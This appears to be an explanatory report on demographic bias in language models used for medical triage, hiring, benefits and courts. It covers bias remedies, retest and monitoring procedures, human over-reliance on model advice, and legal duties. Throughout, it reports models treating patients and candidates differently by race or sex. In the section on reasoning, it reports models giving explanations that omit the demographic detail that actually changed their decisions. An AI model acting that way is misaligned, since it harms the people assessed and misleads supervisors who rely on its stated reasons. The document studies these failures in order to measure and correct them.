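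This is a plausible route for bias, but the study did not test it with race hidden, because every prompt stated the patient's race, sex and age. The ambulance sentence also mentioned a delay in finding transport, so the model may have been reacting to the delay.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) came closer to testing a proxy on its own by adding membership of a college alumni group to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and character, so race may not fully explain the preference. In medicine and public services, removing a name would likewise leave dialect and disparaging notes in the text.

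### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort and doesn't change the details of the case. If it works, it does so by making the model more likely to give answers that ignore the patient's group, but it also puts words like "gender" and "race" into the prompt.

EQUITRIAGE instructed models to use only clinical signs of severity. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement, while DeepSeek's fell only from 2.15 to 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its ratio fell to 0.80, a net disadvantage to men of about 4 points. The model had shown no clear bias before the instruction, but with it was about as biased against men as DeepSeek was against women.

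Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can ignore what it has read. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people of four races and two sexes. They also removed race and sex from each case to get each model's baseline decision. The figures below are average distances from that baseline, in log-odds.

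| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some average gaps between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the models gave without the information. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when told to answer as if it did not have the information. Log-odds exaggerate some of these changes, since a move from 99% to 99.9% counts about as much as one from 50% to 91%. Even so, a smaller gap between groups is poor evidence that a model has ignored the information.

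The method that worked was to send the case, without race and sex, to a fresh copy of the model and then give its answer to the first copy, which usually accepted it. This requires at least one extra run of the model per decision. The method was unreliable when the models had to start it themselves, because they did so in at most 35% of cases and often left "he" or "she" in the text they sent. A developer would do better to remove these details with separate software and check a sample by hand.

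Anti-bias instructions can also stop working in realistic prompts, as they did in Karvonen and Marks' hiring study. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture increased the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Deleting the description's praise of diversity did not remove the bias in the three commercial models the researchers checked. In Huijzer and Chen's tests for the Dutch benefits agency, the best of several instructions reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by only 27% on average.

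### Asking for reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning makes a model write out the relevant facts before it answers, so those facts have more influence on the next tokens. In principle, stereotypes should then have less influence on the answer.

In EQUITRIAGE, it reduced agreement with the nurses in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. DeepSeek's flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Gemini's stayed at about 12%, but only because it put 93% of patients at level 1, the level for people who need resuscitation, compared with 1.6% under the ordinary prompt. Young and Matthews suggest that when a model lists risk factors, it treats each one as a reason for more urgency.

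The limit on answer length may explain the result instead. The researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, and the reasoning prompt asked for the level at the end. If the limit cut off long answers, the software may have picked up the wrong number, perhaps from a numbered step. This is a guess, but anyone repeating the test should raise the limit and read some of the answers before concluding that the reasoning caused the result.

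Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, got a similarly bad result from Llama 3.1 8B when it had to identify which of 16 diseases appeared in hospital discharge summaries. Reasoning corrected 35.7% of the model's errors but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong. They counted unusable replies as wrong, so formatting may again explain some of these new errors. Reasoning worked better in Huang and colleagues' study of stigmatising notes, where it reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and helped more than having the model rewrite the note first.

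A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of its bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, so a supervisor reading them would have found only ordinary comments about the candidates.

### Further training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using examples of the right answer. If the examples rely on vital signs and disregard housing, the model can learn to do the same. But examples taken from past decisions will also teach the model any bias in those decisions, and general medical training does not by itself remove bias. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) found the most widespread bias in two models that other developers had adapted for medicine. For one of them, Llama 3-OpenBioLLM,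 the probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between groups in six of ten cases.

Their remedy was a form of preference training that needs no human ratings. A teacher model answers a medical question that does not mention the patient's group. The researchers add a randomly chosen race or sex to the question, and the model in training answers this version twice. Software then picks the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as the winner. Training minimises

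loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the winner − average log-probability of the loser) − γ)

The averages are per token, so a long answer has no automatic advantage. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, β scales the gap between the two averages, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable than the loser. Over many questions, the model learns to answer as it would have without the demographic detail.

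About 1,500 questions were enough for the method to shrink the gaps between groups in all four models, on separate tests of pain treatment, referral and judgments of patients. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions did not fall much. The method also worked, though slightly less well, when each model served as its own teacher, so the benefit did not depend entirely on a better model's answers.

Poulain and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Their test questions stated race and sex openly, as the training questions did, and they did not test names, dialect or disparaging notes. The winning answer is only the one closer to the teacher's, so both answers may be fair or both biased. Someone has to remove questions where sex or race should change the answer, or the training will teach the model to ignore sex and race there too. A hospital that uses a commercial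 model through an interface usually cannot apply the method.

### Editing internal representations

The most direct approach changes the activations a model computes while it reads. Karvonen and Marks ran prompts about Black and White people through a model, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. That gave a direction, u, along which the two groups differ. At every layer and token, they then replaced each activation v with

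v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If prompts about Black people average 4 and prompts about White people average 2, the edit sets the value to 3 for every prompt. The rest of the activation doesn't change, including any information about skills and experience. The researchers did the same for sex.

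In four open models, the edit reduced hiring gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, even with the realistic company descriptions where the instructions had failed. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using other prompts, which stated race and sex or implied them with names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

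Hiring is an easy case for this method because sex and race should hardly ever matter there. The results may not carry over to medicine or law, where such traits can be relevant. If the method flattened a triage model's representation of sex, the model might be slower to flag an ectopic pregnancy, and a legal model with nationality flattened could give wrong advice about visas. Karvonen and Marks also covered only Black and White candidates who were men or women.

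Two later methods are more selective. Sakib and colleagues check which answer a model favours at an early layer and at the last one. If the preference grows, they strengthen it. If it stalls on "yes", they push against it, and if the two layers disagree, they leave the answer alone. They don't need to know which detail causes the bias. The method corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were far more numerous, it fixed about two errors for each correct answer lost. When the researchers changed only the patient's gender, the diagnosis of high blood pressure changed in 53.5% of cases before the correction and 38.0% after it, which is still too often for clinical use.

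*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) edited activations in six models to reduce bias against the dialect. A model pushed towards a dialect may start to caricature it, so the study also checked for exaggeration, and other studies could do the same. The edited text counted as exaggerated in 5.1% of pairs, compared with 35.2% for the unedited text.

### Overcorrection and lost information

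Telling a model to consider equity can lead it to introduce patient traits that the question did not mention. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added one sentence about equity to 2,000 medical questions and gave them to 47 models. The share of answers that introduced a race, income or other trait absent from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Neutral instructions of similar length had far less effect. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a woman's painless neck swelling as silent thyroiditis without the added sentence. When the prompt included a sentence about disparities affecting minorities, the model discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose the wrong thyroid condition.

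Most of the additions were harmless remarks about populations. A grading model judged that the additions changed the chosen answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always for the worse. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%, so either the sentence improved some other answers or the grading model attributed too many changes to it. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording, so rewording is an easy way for developers to limit the problem.

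A model that avoids using race can also discard relevant information. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined how models judge the reliability of someone who reports a fact. If a prompt says that a Black person reports something with 80% reliability, a model can use the 80% and ignore the person's race, or it can avoid the subject of race and disregard the report as well. Leading models often disregarded the report, at rates that depended on how the prompt described the person. An audit will not find this problem if it compares only average trust or looks only at the cases a model agreed to assess. In triage, a model with the same problem would treat a patient's account of pain as uninformative because the same sentence mentions ethnicity. Testers should therefore count refusals and non-answers separately for each group.

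A remedy may also overcorrect, leaving a model that favours the group it used to disadvantage, as many models already do with Black and Arab names in hiring. A test that measures only the old disadvantage will miss this.

### A retest procedure

A retest usually has to be larger than the test that found the problem. With DeepSeek's flip rate of 12%, about 480 pairs would be enough to detect its 4.4-point bias against women. An equivalence test would need roughly 2,600 pairs to show that a remedy had left less than 2 points of bias in either direction, even if no bias remained.

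1. Before running anything, write down the largest remaining gap and the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable. These limits should apply in both directions, so that a reversed bias also fails.

2. Use new cases. If the team chose an instruction because it did best on 200 cases, part of its success on those cases is luck. Keep a separate set that nobody looks at until the remedy is final.

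3. Test with the signal that revealed the bias and with at least one other. A model trained to disregard the words "Black woman" may still respond to a name, a dialect or a doubtful phrase in the notes.

4. Rerun identical prompts under the new settings, because a remedy can change the amount of random variation. Then compare the direction of the changes, and not just the flip rate.

5. Report accuracy beside fairness, separately for each group. Count the errors the remedy corrected and the right answers it spoiled, and note how many of the latter were missed emergencies. Include some cases in which age, sex or pregnancy ought to change the answer, and some with an added danger sign such as a seizure. A model that has stopped responding to these has become less useful, however fair it looks.

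6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the software or the provider changes. In their later pain audit, Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration that an organisation actually uses. Full retests are expensive, so a hospital could keep a few hundred fixed pairs for small changes of wording and save the larger set of unseen cases for a new model. The small set can reveal a sudden deterioration, but it is too small to show that the bias is still within the limit.

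## Relying on the model: human review, monitoring and legal duties

A clinician reviewing a model's advice can miss bias because they see one answer about one patient, not what the model would have written about someone else. In the gender audit of triage, DeepSeek put women at a net disadvantage in about four of every hundred pairs. A nurse could find each of those ratings reasonable and never notice the pattern. Yet organisations often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a nurse, caseworker or judge makes the final decision. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) also relies on human review, concluding that clinicians "must serve as the ultimate safeguard" because models do not reliably correct themselves.

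The problem gets worse when fifty hospitals share one model, because the model repeats the same error in all of them. Nurses differ in their prejudices, so a patient whom one nurse underrates may do better with the next. With a shared model, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong assessment. Millions of people also ask chatbots about their health, usually with nobody reviewing the answers.

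### Biased advice in an emergency

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people correct a biased model or follow it. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether he was Black or White and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

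Some participants got no advice. The others saw advice from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained either to treat the groups alike or to suggest calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that the model had identified a risk of violence. The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police for Black men compared with White men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention.

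| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, Black men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for biased instructions were statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men. Clinical experience did little to reduce the effect of the biased instructions.

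The evidence that flags are safer is uneven. For clinicians judging Black men, the 95% intervals around 1.54 and 1.12 overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. A better measure is how far participants followed the biased model when it favoured calling the police. An instruction nearly tripled clinicians' odds of calling the police (odds ratio 2.82), while a flag had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87).

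Clinicians were also less influenced by good advice when it came as descriptive flags instead of instructions. With the unbiased model, their odds ratio for following the advice fell from 2.74 to 1.57. Non-experts did not follow the flags to a significant degree. A hospital that replaces instructions with descriptions may therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate model.

The result also does not show that every description is harmless. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems are not neutral, because they can favour some goals and values over others. The flag in this experiment was one short sentence, and participants could check it against the whole call summary, but a care manager who reads a model's summary instead of the record cannot check it that way.

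The experiment used an old model with a deliberately strong bias. It also stated each man's race outright, which may have made participants more cautious. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants who received no advice might have shown prejudice if a name or an accent had indicated race instead.

### Physicians using GPT-4

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result with real advice from GPT-4. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman using the same script. They answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice, and could then change their answers.

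| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The advice raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The physicians did better with the Black woman throughout, contrary to an earlier study with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

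This trial cannot show that physicians resist biased advice, because GPT-4's advice was not biased. For the first two questions everyone saw the same prepared text, and the researchers found no change in GPT-4's suggestions when they varied the patient's race or sex. The trial also had only one case and no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. Its result may not hold for later versions of the product. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, when the correct answer was to send the patient to the emergency department.

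Together, the two experiments suggest that people tend to follow a model's advice whether or not it is fair. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment with a similar result. People chose the candidates that a race-biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time, but without the AI they chose equally between groups.

### Training, experience and explanations

More recent trials have mostly planted medical errors in the advice rather than bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Despite this training, those who received advice with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received sound advice.

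Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust. Hospital staff could come to trust a triage model in the same way if it handled most patients well.

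Explanations are a weak remedy too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which 572 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, some with help from an imaging model. Two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Miliard's *JAMA research* reports that showing how the model reached its answer did not meaningfully offset its bias. A language model's explanation may help even less, since it can leave out the detail that changed the answer.

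Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment, so physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors or bias, so the trial does not show that physicians would have caught them.

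Professionals may not notice that they are relying on a model. Most of the trainee GPs interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) said they remained responsible for decisions, but three recalled cases where a model's answer had nearly swayed them.

No 2026 trial seems to have tested whether clinicians detect demographic bias in a current language model's advice. Researchers could test this with a small change to an existing design. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Researchers could replace those errors with advice that is slightly less urgent for one demographic group and see whether the physicians notice.

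### Could the model be fairer than the people it assists?

A biased model could still improve care if the people using it are more biased. American health care already treats groups differently. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (2026) cites a study of 808 women eligible for statins, in which Black women had about half the odds of reporting that they took them. In *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling*, Hagiwara, Shin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 patients and 15 clinicians. Black patients reported lower satisfaction and a weaker relationship with the clinician when the clinician held stereotypes that favoured White patients. Both findings are correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that patients would be treated fairly without the model.

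*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had bias rates of 0.26 to 0.33 on the study's questions. The researchers doubt that clinicians would do much better, but they say the two cannot yet be compared directly because no clinicians took the same test.

A fair comparison would give clinicians and the model the same cases with the same identity signals. Each clinician would see only one version of a case, so that nobody could guess the purpose by comparing versions. A further group of clinicians would have the model's help, because that is how a hospital would use it. Suppose clinicians adopt the model's answer in a share a of cases and otherwise decide alone. Then

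gap with the model's help = a × model's gap + (1 − a) × clinicians' own gap

If clinicians alone refer one group 10 percentage points less often and the model recommends referring it 4 points less often, a biased model can make treatment fairer. When clinicians adopt half of its answers, the gap falls from 10 points to 7. If the clinicians had no gap of their own, as Adam and colleagues found for their participants, the same model would create a 2-point gap.

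The equation assumes that clinicians accept the model's advice equally often for both groups of patients. If they accept it more readily when it fits a stereotype, the gap when they use the model could be larger than both the model's gap and their own unaided gap. A hospital can detect this only by testing clinicians as they use the model, not by testing the model and its staff separately.

Even a model that is no fairer than its users is easier to test and correct than they are. A tester can give it ten thousand paired cases in a day and then change it, which nobody can do with a department's nurses, but this is an advantage only if someone runs the tests.

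### Developers' rules and published tests

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to treat similar people consistently and not to discriminate by protected traits unless the law or the context requires a distinction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, bars Claude from helping a business discriminate illegally against its own users, even when the business instructs it to.

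Both rules allow justified differences, such as asking about pregnancy. But they describe intended behaviour, and a model can break them without any visible sign, for example by giving a woman with a headache a later appointment than it would give a man.

The 2025 system cards released with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report scores on BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes that invite a stereotype. These scores help spot a sharp decline between versions. A hospital or benefits office should ask the supplier for paired results on the task it will use the model for, including the number of pairs and the noise floor, and run its own test if the supplier has none.

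### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring starts with a log. For each case, an organisation should record the exact model version, the prompt and settings, the model's answer, the person's decision and the reason for any change. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a new gap between groups came from a change in the model or in the patients. The log will contain sensitive information, so the organisation also has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

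The log shows how often staff overrule the model. If they accept 99% of its ratings, human review may be doing very little, or the model may nearly always be right. If they overrule it more often for one group, the model may be worse for that group, or staff may trust it less there. To tell which explanation is right, experienced clinicians can review a random sample of cases from each group without seeing the model's answers. Training exercises with planted errors can also show whether staff are still checking its ratings.

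Paired tests should continue on a schedule, even if the supplier has announced no change. With a flip rate of 12%, a monthly run of 300 pairs would reliably detect a shift of about 6 percentage points. However, at the usual 5% threshold, a model with no bias has a 46% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests. If the model fails one test, an organisation can immediately run a larger one, and act if the model fails that too.

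Paired tests cannot find bias that comes through a proxy, so monitoring must also track people's outcomes. A hospital can compare the share of emergencies the model missed in each group, and a benefits office can compare how often claimants in each group win on appeal. Collecting enough cases takes time. If the model misses 5% of emergencies in one group and 7% in another, the hospital needs roughly 2,200 emergencies from each group to detect the difference reliably. Several hospitals using the same model could detect it sooner by pooling their results.

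Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. A patient rarely knows what the model told anyone else, so staff should not expect complainants to prove discrimination. Staff can take the case from the log, change the detail suspected of affecting the advice, and run each version twenty times. For a consumer chatbot, only the company has the records to do this. The company should offer a way to report suspected unfair advice, separate from the button for disliking an answer.

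Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the model off. The organisation should decide beforehand what would trigger a shutdown, such as a confirmed gap between groups that exceeds its limit, or a missed danger sign in the fixed test cases. It also needs a way to work without the model, because a department whose nurses no longer triage unaided will hesitate to suspend the model even when the evidence is clear.

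### Legal duties in December 2026

Very few laws currently require organisations to do this monitoring, and the most detailed European duties will not take effect for at least a year.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US health rule on patient care decision support tools | In force |
| Texas ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully | In force since January 2026 |
| EU permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | In force since July 2026, with strict conditions |
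| Colorado law on automated decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, including triage, benefits, migration and justice | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| EU deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

### The US health rule

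Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of a 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the term covers software and even paper flowcharts for triage. A language model that helps a hospital assess patients would plainly qualify.

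The rule generally bans discrimination through such tools and, since May 2025, has also imposed two specific duties. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not prescribe a test or a maximum gap between groups.

A hospital that carried out the duty to identify tools by looking only for those that use race as an input would have missed the care-management algorithm, which did not use race. The general ban would still apply to that algorithm. Most triage prompts include age and sex, so it is hard for a hospital to argue that a language model falls outside the specific duties.

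In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left these duties in place. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the void provisions, and section 92.210 is not among them. The department will not enforce the void parts, so the rule gives transgender patients less protection when a model treats them differently because of gender identity than when it does so because of race.

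Section 1557 applies only where there is federal funding, so it usually does not cover a company that sells a health chatbot directly to the public.

### Colorado, Texas and the federal orders

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI discrimination in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, instead requires notice, records and a chance to challenge a decision. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about health care, public benefits, housing, jobs and some other services.

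An organisation that uses such technology must tell people beforehand. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how to ask for a correction or human review. It must keep records, which may include version identifiers, for three years. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to overrule the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reliance experiments suggest these requirements are sensible, but the organisation only has to offer review where it is "commercially reasonable".

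The exemptions remove many of the uses that matter most here:

- Hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt. They need give patients only a general notice, with fuller disclosure when a tool decides who gets financial help.
- Tools that someone uses solely to summarise or draft material for human review are exempt, although Gemma's summaries of care records described men's and women's needs differently.
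- A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them.

If a chatbot wrongly discourages a claimant from applying, the claimant would also have no decision to appeal. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the new law for the number of its exemptions and for not letting individuals sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and a court can divide the blame between the developer and the organisation that used the model.

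A lawsuit by xAI that was pending in May could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Texas law bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. The law is therefore poorly suited to most of the bias in this field, which developers did not intend or know about.

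Federal policy has moved in the same direction. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended disparate impact. Another, in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order can repeal a statute, so Section 1557 and the states' civil rights laws still apply. But an organisation is now less likely to face a federal investigation over a disparity it did not intend.

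### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes several uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients, decisions on eligibility for public benefits, the examination of asylum and visa applications, and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. Providers of systems for these uses will have to examine their data for bias, keep logs and design for human oversight. Organisations using the systems will have to monitor them and suspend use if they find a serious risk.

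These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027, citing the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older triage model for years without meeting the new requirements.

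The same regulation makes testing for bias easier in the meantime. European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health or religion, which can prevent an organisation from comparing outcomes by group. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let developers and users of AI process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data would not be adequate, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article permits organisations that only use a high-risk system to process this data, but does not require them to look for bias.

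Equality bodies can also request the documents that companies and public offices produce under the Act. That power will be of limited use for high-risk systems until the duties to produce most of those documents take effect.

### Guidance for judges

Courts have relied mainly on guidance. In England and Wales, guidance revised in October 2025 warns judges that AI tools reflect the errors and biases of their training data, and refers them to the judiciary's handbook on equal treatment. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name.

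In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that the judge in the Cartagena case had not handed the decision to ChatGPT, because the ruling already had its own legal reasoning. But the court held that AI must not replace a judge's judgement, and it called for national guidelines.

A judge who follows such guidance can check a citation or a quoted statute. Checking for bias is harder, because the judge sees only the answer for the parties in the case. The court administration that buys the tool is better placed to test it on paired cases, and could give judges the results along with the warning.
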